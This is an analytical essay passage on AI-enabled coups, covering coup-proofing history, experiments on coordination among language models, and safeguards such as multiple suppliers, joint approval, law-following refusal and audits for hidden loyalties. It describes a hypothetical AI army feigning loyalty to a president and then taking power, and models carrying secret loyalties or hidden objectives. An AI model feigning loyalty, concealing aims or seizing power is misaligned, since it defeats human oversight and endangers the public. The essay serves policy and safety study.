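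A model therefore still depends on several groups of people to use force. Commanders decide on the mission, and operators choose targets or set the area in which a weapon may search for them. Crews arm, launch, recharge and repair the machines, and technicians maintain the software and radio links. Any of them could refuse to take part in a coup, but there are fewer of them than riflemen in an ordinary unit, so a plotter has fewer people to win over. An operator many kilometres away may also find it easier to act against a crowd than a soldier standing in front of it.

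Companies can refuse too. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A supplier's refusal is a weaker check than an army's, because a government can replace a supplier much faster than an army.

### What Claude Mythos changes

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Some people who study AI-enabled coups concluded that the danger had become more immediate, because a small group with such a model could disrupt important systems at a decisive moment with less expertise and fewer accomplices than before.

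The point about accomplices is sound, as Davidson's figure of a loyal tenth shows. Hackers may find it easier to stop a system than to command it, so hacking could keep other forces from acting against a small plot. It would not supply the loyal tenth, though, because armies do not yet have large autonomous forces for a hacker to take over. Cutting communications could also hurt the plotters, who need other officers to hear that they have won.

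The evidence about Mythos itself comes mostly from test networks and ordinary software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws harder to judge.

A second worry is that by choosing who could use the model in Glasswing, Anthropic also chose who could prepare for attacks by similar models, and no law or elected body had set the criteria. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought describes, and it did not last long. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse. By December, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models had broken into a far harder simulated network than the one Mythos had been the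 first to beat. Exclusive access for a few months would be more dangerous if AI progress became fast enough to make that a very large lead. People inside a company may also be able to use its models without the safeguards that the public gets.

### Governing afterwards

A coup that wins over the army can still fail if nobody else cooperates. In the interview, Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied with it. He did not name the government, but the description fits the later years of General Acheampong's rule, when doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike in 1977 and Acheampong promised a return to civilian rule. Soldiers belong to the society they govern, as Davidson pointed out, and they need its hospitals, ports and power stations to work. Sufficiently powerful AI might let rulers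 replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

Replacing workers would take far more automation than a coup does. A plotter might need a few battalions of machines to seize the capital, but he would need machines throughout the economy before he could ignore a general strike. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. A ruler's dependence on taxpayers might weaken sooner than his dependence on workers. A government that can raise most of its revenue by taxing AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues have little need of taxpayers.

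The prospect of automation could also make a coup harder to start. Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. Officers can foresee this too, and those who doubt a plotter's promises will want better odds before they join him. A plotter who still needs human helpers therefore has a reason to hide how little he will need them later.

### Seizure for a person and seizure by the AI

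In all these scenarios, a human gives the orders. But a human-led coup could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals. Davidson imagines a president who uses a robot army to seize power. He believes the army is loyal, but it is only pretending to be, and the AI later takes power from him. The AI would not need rank or comrades, because the president's own standing would have given it control of the army.

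When a person stages a coup with machines, the machines act together because their makers built them to obey that person. A takeover by many AI systems has no such person, so the systems would need some other way to act together. Premise five then depends on whether machines face a coordination problem like the one officers face.

People who study AI risk have argued for years in online forums about whether AI systems would act together. One side says that treating "the AI" as a single actor repeats the mistake of treating "the military" as one. A coup is hard because thousands of people have to coordinate without detection, and a billion copies of a model would have to do the same. AI systems might prefer to gain wealth and influence lawfully, as most ambitious people do. They would also start out serving different owners, and nothing obvious would make them regard humanity as their common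 enemy.

The other side replies that copies of a model have nearly the same values, that a developer can send one change to millions of them at once, and that programs might be able to inspect one another's code before making a deal. Systems with different aims could still cooperate against people, much as European powers that had fought one another for centuries divided up much of Africa with little fighting among themselves. An AI choosing allies might also prefer other AI systems to people because AI systems would be gaining power relative to people.

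Identical reasoning would help copies of a model coordinate, but it would not be enough by itself. A commander who knows that the other nine will decide exactly as he does has no coordination problem, because if he joins, they all join. But the commanders in the global game differed only in their private estimates of the government's strength, and each still had to guess what the others would do. Copies of a model running in a drone, a ministry and a power station would also see different things, and none would know exactly what the others had seen. They would not have this problem if they could pool their information.

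### Conventions and focal points among language models

Experiments with language models test parts of this dispute, and the simplest show that groups of copies can settle on a convention without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. A pair gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each copy remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the whole group soon used the same letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

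Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a letter other than the group's. In a comparable experiment with people, about a quarter of the group doing this was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from about 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. One group gave up its letter without any of these agents. Davidson's figure of a tenth could therefore be far more than enough in one population and far too little in another. But the agents had only points at stake and no reason to be loyal to a letter.

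Choosing correctly at the first attempt, with no earlier meetings, is harder. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a two-player game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and wants Bob to know which. She can freely turn a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrongly. Removing the wall therefore guarantees them 5 points. Using the light gives them 20*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the chance that Bob understands the signal, so it is better only if *p* is above 0.75. With no agreed code, *p* is one half, so Alice should remove the wall.

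Leading models often used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural sign for a cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated it as the sign for a dog. Gemini did well with copies of itself because it used the same code each time, but most models were not this consistent. When the instructions told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. It now turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, which told Bob nothing. GPT-5.2 behaved as if a copy were bound to understand it, an assumption that would let copies act as one if it were true, but here it was wrong.

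More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Two small models found the safe answer that larger ones missed, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. But Hayler and colleagues found that the agents consistently took the safe 5 when they all received the same short text of general principles for coordination. Systems from different companies could therefore become better at coordinating simply because their developers trained them on similar documents.

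Copies of the same AI model do well when success means making the same choice. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play about 53,000 games in which each player knew only that the others ran the same model. On their scale, 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 was the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. In games that rewarded different choices, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to choose the same action. A coup requires dividing up tasks, such as seizing the palace and the television station, and copies that could not communicate might all choose the same one.

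Larger teams also did worse. In coordination games for teams totalling four to six agents, the best score was 0.13 when each agent had two options and below zero when each had three. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the strongest models in teams because it would have cost too much, so the result may not hold for them.

Similarity also helps models coordinate when they are not copies of each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 276 pairings of 23 open models and measured how similarly the two models in each pair represented the same texts internally. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner tried to guess a secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar.

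Language models also use focal points. In an example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to match another player's choice between "Alpha" and "Beta". It picked Alpha because Alpha came first in the alphabet and in the description, citing Schelling's idea of focal points. Most models in the benchmark behaved similarly.

However, the options that stand out to models often differ from those that stand out to people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to volunteers in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Asked to match one another on a list of years, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. On a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, while models tended to pick whichever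 came first. Models from the same family matched one another better than models from different families, and longer reasoning did not help.

Aharon and colleagues also pooled people's answers with those of one OpenAI model. Their index of coordination is 1 when everyone chooses at random and rises as people agree more. People scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham when they were trying to match, and adding the model's answers lowered these scores by 0.54 and 0.87. Telling the model to think about human culture narrowed the gap. To get officers to converge on something, an AI would have to predict what stood out to them, and by default it might pick the prime number instead.

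When AI models of unequal ability interact in a group, the group tends to follow the most capable one. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 24 agents, with equal numbers of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each model began with its own meaningless five-letter label, and the agents then heard one another's labels in random pairs. In all seven families, the group adopted the most capable model's label most often. When only two models took part, the larger one's label won 81 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 5 models and 67 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

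Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a weight, which measures how strongly it repeats the majority view in its own memory. In their equation for two labels, each label's share of what the agents say is multiplied by its model's weight, and the label with the larger product spreads. They estimated weights of 3.44 for the largest of Google's Gemma 4 models and 2.52 for the smallest. By that equation, the small model's label spreads only if it already has more than about 58 per cent of the group, while the large model's label needs only about 42 per cent. Greater capability gave a model more influence, a little as rank does, although no agent knew which model it was talking to.

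Among models of similar size from three different families, none clearly led, and their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time. If this pattern carried over to a takeover, one dominant AI system would be more dangerous than several equals, which might split like an army whose generals disagree. But the labels in the experiment were meaningless, and a system with aims of its own might resist a stronger one's choice.

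Suspicion makes agreement harder for machines, as it does for officers. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents exchange proposals until they settled on a number that one of them had originally held. Without any saboteurs, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded, and the success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. For the better of the two models, merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut the success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs, the groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong answer. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures even when there were few enough saboteurs that, by a classical theorem, some procedure guarantees agreement.

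These were small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do much better. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that the largest group able to reach agreement grew exponentially with a model's language ability, and that for the best models of the time it already exceeded the usual size of informal human groups. The agents in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise also cooperated to some extent outside any game. Many of the failures above would disappear if the systems could exchange messages, so much depends on whether people can read and understand those messages.

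## Coup-proofing people and machines

Rulers have long tried to control which armed people can communicate and what they can conclude about one another. Such measures are called coup-proofing, which Quinlivan sees as, in essence, building structures that make it hard for a small group to use part of the state against the rest. He studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, in a region where plotters attempted 55 coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980 and succeeded in about half. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone, yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized power there in 1970, was still president when Quinlivan published in 1999.

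### Which belief or channel each device breaks

The most common method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler keeps a second armed force alongside the army. Quinlivan argues that this force must be loyal, well armed and close enough to the capital to fight rebels there, but need not be able to win a civil war. In the 1970s, Saudi Arabia posted its regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. The Guard recruited from tribes that had stayed loyal to the founding king during a 1929 revolt.

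A rival force undermines the belief that enough others will join a coup. In the earlier example of the false broadcast, a commander thought the coup needed five of his nine colleagues and that each was 70 per cent likely to join, which gave it about a 90 per cent chance. If a loyal guard raises the number needed to seven, the chance drops to 46 per cent. The neutral commander, who needs at least a 60 per cent chance of success to join, now stays in barracks, although his opinion of his colleagues has not changed.

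Separate chains of command make it harder for commanders to discover that they might agree. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies counterbalancing, explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020) that the rival force reports to an interior minister or directly to the ruler. The heads of a unified army can meet without arousing suspicion, as Ghana's generals did in 1978, but the heads of rival forces rarely have a reason to meet. A general also can't send the rival force an order that looks routine. Asad went further and dealt with his subordinates mostly by telephoning them, and only three or four security chiefs could call him.

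Informers make private conversation dangerous. Suppose one in twenty of an officer's colleagues is a plotter who would sound him out, and another one in twenty is an informer who would do the same to test him. Half of the approaches he receives are then traps, so he does best to report them all. Rulers also have to watch the agencies that employ informers. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who ran Iraq's only powerful security agency, nearly overthrew the government despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq then created more security agencies and had them spy on one another.

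Many rulers also rotate commanders, a device Quinlivan does not list. Rotation limits what officers know about one another. A far-sighted commander can keep a cascade going if he knows who would follow him, and he learns that by serving beside the same people for years. An officer who changes posts every year also has little time to win his soldiers' personal loyalty.

Placing relatives in key posts helps protect a ruler because relatives have little reason to trust plotters' promises. A president's cousin can expect the new rulers to remove him whether he helps them or not, so he gains nothing by joining even a coup that is almost certain to succeed. Shared guilt has a similar effect. When Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived, so other members of the security services could see that changing sides was unlikely to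 save them.

A ruler seldom has enough relatives or members of his own community to fill all his forces. Asad's religious community, the Alawites, made up 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 14 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while Northern Ireland needed about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during its conflict. The Alawites could therefore just about police the country, but they could not also supply a large army to defend it.

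Relatives who command troops can also become rivals. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, meant to succeed him. Asad kept power because he had other favoured units to bring in against Rifaat's, and the two sides faced each other for over a month. The sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly ordered their followers to leave Rifaat's force. The brothers settled the matter in person, and Rifaat soon went into exile.

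Punishment and pay change the payoffs but not the channels. If the penalty for joining a failed coup doubles from −6 to −12, the neutral commander could lose 12 or gain 4, so his bar rises from 0.6 to 12/16, or 0.75. In the global game, the strength of the strongest government that such commanders could topple falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A pay rise worth 2, which he would lose only by joining a failed coup, raises the bar to 8/12, or about 0.67. Punishing people at random lowers the bar, for the reason Capozza gives about terror. Generous budgets also buy weapons, and *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) starts from the expectation that a better-funded army will be less willing to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if it does.

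Quinlivan also counts training officers well as a way to prevent coups. A skilled officer knows how much force it takes to defeat a presidential guard, so he wants more units before he moves. Recruiting them means approaching more people, any of whom could give the plot away. But *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, considers whether military academies may add to the risk of coups. Cadets who spend years together learn whom they can trust, which is knowledge that rotation is meant to destroy.

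### What counterbalancing has achieved

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) used data on security forces around the world to test counterbalancing, in which rulers divide their forces. Coups against rulers who did this were less likely to succeed, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. According to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), De Bruin's later book draws on more than 2,200 documents and other sources about the forces of 110 countries over fifty years. The book covers both failed and successful coups, whereas many earlier studies looked only at rulers who survived.

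Coordination alone does not easily explain why a separate force built to protect a ruler helps prevent coups. De Bruin closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that trouble coordinating the different forces mattered less than some soldiers' reasons to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes this as a commitment problem. New rulers have good reason to disband a force that the old ruler built to protect himself, so its members doubt any promise that they will keep their places.

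Such people fight when others don't because they have more to lose from a coup. Suppose the head of the presidential guard would lose 10 if the coup won. He would lose 3 by resisting, whatever the outcome, but would cut the coup's chance of success from 70 to 30 per cent. That reduces his expected loss from the coup by 4, so he resists. An army commander who would lose only 2 under the new rulers would reduce his expected loss by only 0.8, so he stays in barracks.

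But officers still have to form expectations, and because they know the guard's motive, they expect it to resist. That can deter them before the guard fires a shot. With sixteen cases, it is hard to separate this deterrence from the effect of the fighting itself, but the cases are some evidence that blocking communication is a smaller part of coup-proofing than the devices above might imply.

Counterbalancing carries a risk, because soldiers resent rivals. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. In a review for The Strategy Bridge, Emily VanMeter reports that this held for new militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies fit this pattern only partly. Governments in Sierra Leone and Cuba lasted after creating paramilitary police,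 and Mali's president fell after creating a militia, but Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah fell after building up a presidential guard. De Bruin also could not rule out that rulers already at higher risk of a coup are the ones who create new forces.

Armed rivals also make a coup more likely to become a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into a civil war.

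Other researchers are less enthusiastic about the benefits. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, found counterbalancing unimpressive at preventing coups and noted that De Bruin's own results agree. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that in the Middle East and North Africa, the best method depends on who is plotting. Counterbalancing and high military spending worked better against elite officers than against combat officers. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but that the general risk of a coup remains high however long a ruler stays in power.

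Because a new force may provoke the army, a ruler has to choose when to create one. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025; *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026 issue) finds that dictators choose the aftermath of a failed coup. The study compares how much autocrats divided their forces after surviving a coup with the trend in autocracies that had not had one. The difference was statistically significant but moderate, and the study illustrates it with Sierra Leone and Turkey. The coordination account offers a reason for this timing. Everyone has just seen the government survive, so officers who resent the new force have little reason to expect others to move against the government.

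### The favoured unit and the weakened army

The force that protects a ruler is also the one best placed to remove him. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) argues that the danger comes from elite units that governments built to fight jihadists, often with American support. These units get the best equipment and bear the heaviest losses, and they come to see themselves as the state's real guardians. Officers from such units led the coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Guinea in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022, and members of Benin's special forces failed in an attempt in December 2025. The presidential guard itself led the 2023 coup in Niger.

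The article is a policy commentary on countries that had coups and does not compare them with countries whose elite units stayed loyal, so it cannot show how much such units add to the risk. It does show how a counterweight can fail. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) finds that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has already created a presidential guard as a counterweight. But when the guard itself is plotting, it already has physical control of the president, as Ali Bongo's guard did in Gabon.

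An army whose units cannot easily combine against their ruler also struggles to fight an enemy together. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria and Egypt each received several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack. Syria gave them to its reserves and the units that protected Asad, so the divisions that first attacked Israel had none. The Iraqi army's chief of staff said that the favoured Republican Guard carried out the 1990 invasion of Kuwait without his knowledge.

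Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing generally makes armies less effective in war. This may not trouble a ruler, because a coup would hurt him personally, while a lost province hurts the country. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarises De Bruin's case that Nouri al-Maliki, as Iraq's prime minister, acted rationally when he divided and politicised forces that then performed badly against the Islamic State.

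### Where officers expect one another to refuse

Established democracies mostly do without these devices. American officers, for example, serve together for decades and could easily talk to one another. De Bruin told Hamilton College in 2020 that the American military had internalised a norm of not interfering in politics.

A norm against coups restrains even an officer who does not share it. Suppose a commander favours a coup and would join if it had a 40 per cent chance of success. If he thinks each of his nine colleagues has only a 5 per cent chance of joining, and the coup needs five of them, its chance of success is about 1 in 30,000. He will not even raise the subject, since his colleagues would think him mad and report him. Each officer's silence then confirms what the others expect. Unlike a divided command, the norm does not make the army worse at fighting, but nobody can tell from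 the silence how many officers believe in it. Like footbinding, it could give way quickly if a few respected people broke it in public. De Bruin limits the findings on counterbalancing to countries where norms against coups are weaker.

A norm of staying out of politics also gives poor guidance when the president is the plotter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Obeying the civilian commander-in-chief would have meant clearing the building. Several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026). Within about three hours, 190 members of parliament voted to end martial law. Because the country was watching, every officer could know where the law stood and that his colleagues knew it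 too. Officers needed a norm against following unlawful orders that night, and a public body that could declare which orders were unlawful.

### Stopping an AI with a borrowed face

Most of these devices still work against an AI that acts through people, because those people are still officers who could lose their careers or lives. A commander who would lose 12 by joining a failed coup needs a 75 per cent chance of success to join, whoever wrote the plan. Informers can report a front man's recruits, and a guard that expects dismissal will resist a general with an AI adviser as readily as one without.

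Forged orders need a different defence. An officer can check an order's cryptographic signature or ring back on a number he already has. These checks protect him from an imitation of his general's voice, but they don't help if the real general signs whatever his AI suggests.

Officers also need to reach one another. General Juste kept his division out of the Spanish coup by telephoning the palace. If an officer can ring three colleagues, each with an even chance of knowing that a claim is false, he will discover the truth about 88 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if he can ring only one. Traditional coup-proofing restricts this contact, and rotation means he barely knows the voices of the people he rings. Isolating commanders therefore makes it harder for them to conspire, but also harder for them to detect forged orders. Letting them talk on lines recorded by a separate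 agency might help with both problems, since the recording would discourage plotters but not officers checking an order.

Rival forces lose much of their value as protection against coups if they all consult the same AI, so each force would need its own AI supplier. With a shared system, the army and the guard would still have separate commanders, but the system would hold information that neither commander dared to ask the other for, and whoever controlled it would be in Kzar's position.

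| Device | Against an AI acting through officers | Against machine forces |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Works if the forces use different AI | Works if the machines will resist a coup |
| Separate chains of command | Limits the reach of a forged order, but makes it harder to check | Limits what one person can direct |
| Informers | Catch human recruits | Logs and audits have to do this work |
| Rotation | Helps forgers, since officers know one another less well | Little use, since copies need no acquaintance |
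| Kin in key posts | Relatives are harder to impersonate | Protects only the people who give orders |
| Pay and punishment | Raise the bar for each recruit | No effect |
| Norms | Work if officers can see that an order is unlawful | Work only if the makers build them in |

### Several suppliers

Machines have no careers, relatives or consciences through which a ruler could influence them, so safeguards have to go into how people build and command them. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their military AI with systems from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one system would not affect them all.

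Dividing military machines among several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing. Suppose ten companies each supply one battalion, and one company's machines are secretly loyal to a plotter. He then has the tenth of the forces that Davidson thought could be enough if the rest did nothing. As with human forces, the other nine battalions protect the government only if some of their machines, or the people beside them, resist. Quinlivan distinguishes armies, which threaten a ruler by acting, from security services, which can bring him down by failing to act. Machines that guard a government are like the security services in this respect.

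The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. If each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of providing a system secretly loyal to a plotter, and those chances are unrelated, all three systems will be compromised in one case in 1,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that something the suppliers share corrupts all three, the probability rises to about one in 50. Companies often share training methods, public data and contractors, and sometimes train on one another's outputs. The experiments on coordination among language models found that similar systems understand one another better, which is useful in ordinary work but could also help compromised systems coordinate in a coup.

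Truly independent machines may fight. They would lack the reluctance of Singh's officers to shoot at their own army unless somebody gave them a rule with the same effect, and they could do a lot of damage before a general could intervene. De Bruin's finding about civil war comes from human forces, but it is hard to see why machines would be safer.

The weeks before such a force is ready may also be risky. New counterweights seem to provoke coups partly because soldiers resent the competition. Officers who expected machines to take their jobs, and who knew a coup would be hopeless once the force was ready, would have reason to attempt one before then.

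### More than one hand on the controls

Forethought also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might be able to veto them. The 2026 policy paper adds a cap on the autonomous force any one person can command and technical limits on where weapons will operate.

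Such a cap would have to be low, since even a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest stayed idle.

How well joint approval guards against unlawful orders depends on who the approvers are. Suppose an order needs three of five officials, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an unlawful one. It passes about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if one official decided alone. If a president has filled the posts with loyalists who are each 70 per cent likely to agree, it passes 84 per cent of the time, so the committee is a weaker check than a single loyalist deciding alone. Rulers have long given key posts to relatives to secure this kind of loyalty. A president would find it harder to pack the committee if a legislature or a court chose its members.

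Joint approval also slows the response in war, since an enemy can attack before enough officials have agreed. Three officials who refuse can keep the machines idle, including when the machines are needed to stop a coup.

### Machines that refuse

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI, and colleagues worry about AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for and indifferent to the law. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse seriously unlawful orders, even from those people, and that the law should require this at least of agents that exercise government power.

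A machine that refuses to join a coup has the advantage of facing no coordination problem. A human officer who thinks an order is illegal still wonders whether he will be alone in disobeying it. The machine refuses however likely the coup is to succeed, like a commander who dislikes the coup too much for any chance of success to sway him. If such machines make up a share *r* of the forces, and a coup still needs the same share of all the forces to join, the strongest government that falls has a strength of 0.4(1 − *r*) instead of 0.4. That is 0.30 when a quarter of the forces refuse and 0.20 when half do.

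But that result assumes the plotter needs those forces to join him. A president staging a self-coup usually does, since he needs someone to close the parliament and arrest the judges. An outsider may only need them not to intervene, so their refusal to act protects far better against a self-coup than against a coup by an outsider.

The law can also be unclear during a coup. Forethought notes that an AI may hear contradictory claims about what the law requires, and that some dangerous acts, such as building in a secret loyalty, may not be illegal at all. South Korean officers could rely on a televised vote, but an AI would need a trusted way to learn of such a vote, and plotters would try to forge or block the news. Plotters may also hide the purpose of the help they ask for. Some Turkish soldiers said in 2016 that their officers had told them they were on an exercise, and Forethought warns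 that an AI may not recognise a coup from the small part of it that appears in a single session.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies the idea of refusal to AI that millions of people already use. It warns that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Claude is therefore supposed to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things the constitution forbids outright. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is being gained by a fair process, stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and is exercised openly.

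Under its constitution, Claude should refuse to help with a coup but do little more. It may object, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it, and for now it should not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. These limits are reasonable because an AI that took drastic action whenever it suspected a coup would itself be dangerous, and forged evidence could set it off. Forethought proposes authorising the reporting in advance, by configuring AI to alert several independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. Other people could then act on what would otherwise be a private refusal.

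The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a military customer could buy a model from another company. A model's stated views also don't guarantee its conduct, as the replays of Mythos 5's hacking exercise showed. That exercise had nothing to do with politics, but a refusal that fails under the pressure of a difficult task would offer little protection against a coup.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

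A model that secretly serves someone would pass ordinary refusal tests, so Forethought recommends audits that look for hidden aims. The best evidence that such audits can work is a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

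Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the history of changes to it. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review every piece of code. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that an army can check that the model in its vehicles is the one the auditors examined. These rules have to bind the company's most senior executives, who have the best opportunity to cheat.

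Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a secret loyalty. If an audit would catch it 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the model is much more capable than the auditors' tools, and the audit would catch a secret loyalty only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. Officers who saw a published certificate might treat both models as safe and know that their colleagues did too, so a certificate based on the weaker audit could be worse than none.

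Once a model is in use, logs can do part of what informers do. The 2026 policy paper proposes that American agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. It also proposes that national security whistleblowers be free to speak to Congress. It argues that AI is easier to audit than people because it writes down its reasoning, but this advantage shrinks as models learn to solve hard problems without writing much down. The paper notes that companies are badly placed to monitor use because government contracts often forbid them to keep the data.

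### When the head of state is the plotter

Every safeguard described so far needs somebody to enforce it, and a head of state may control that person. American rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Pentagon directive, which the policy paper notes the government could rescind at any time. The paper recommends putting limits in statute instead, by adding them to the annual defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass.

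Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives reasons to build them anyway. A government cannot change a contract's terms by itself. Other powerful people may resist losing shared control or transparency. And many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so a safeguard that removes that opportunity could stop most of them. The argument about contracts looks weaker since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because a government that cannot change a contract can still punish the supplier and buy elsewhere.

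The coordination account gives another reason for explicit rules. Officials who dislike a leader's small steps towards personal control each have to guess which step the others will oppose. If a statute bars any one person from commanding more than a fixed share of the machines, breaking that limit stands out to everyone as the step to oppose, just as Korean officers could tell from a parliament's vote which orders to refuse. The rule would have to be simple and widely known, so a clause in a classified contract would not work.

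The timing of limits on military machines matters as much as their wording. Forethought's best hope is that people agree on limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the machines. The dictators Kyzym studied tightened their hold just after a failed coup, when their opponents were least able to act together. A president who had survived a coup attempt could plausibly tell the public that human soldiers had betrayed the country, and ask for machines that answered only to the presidency.
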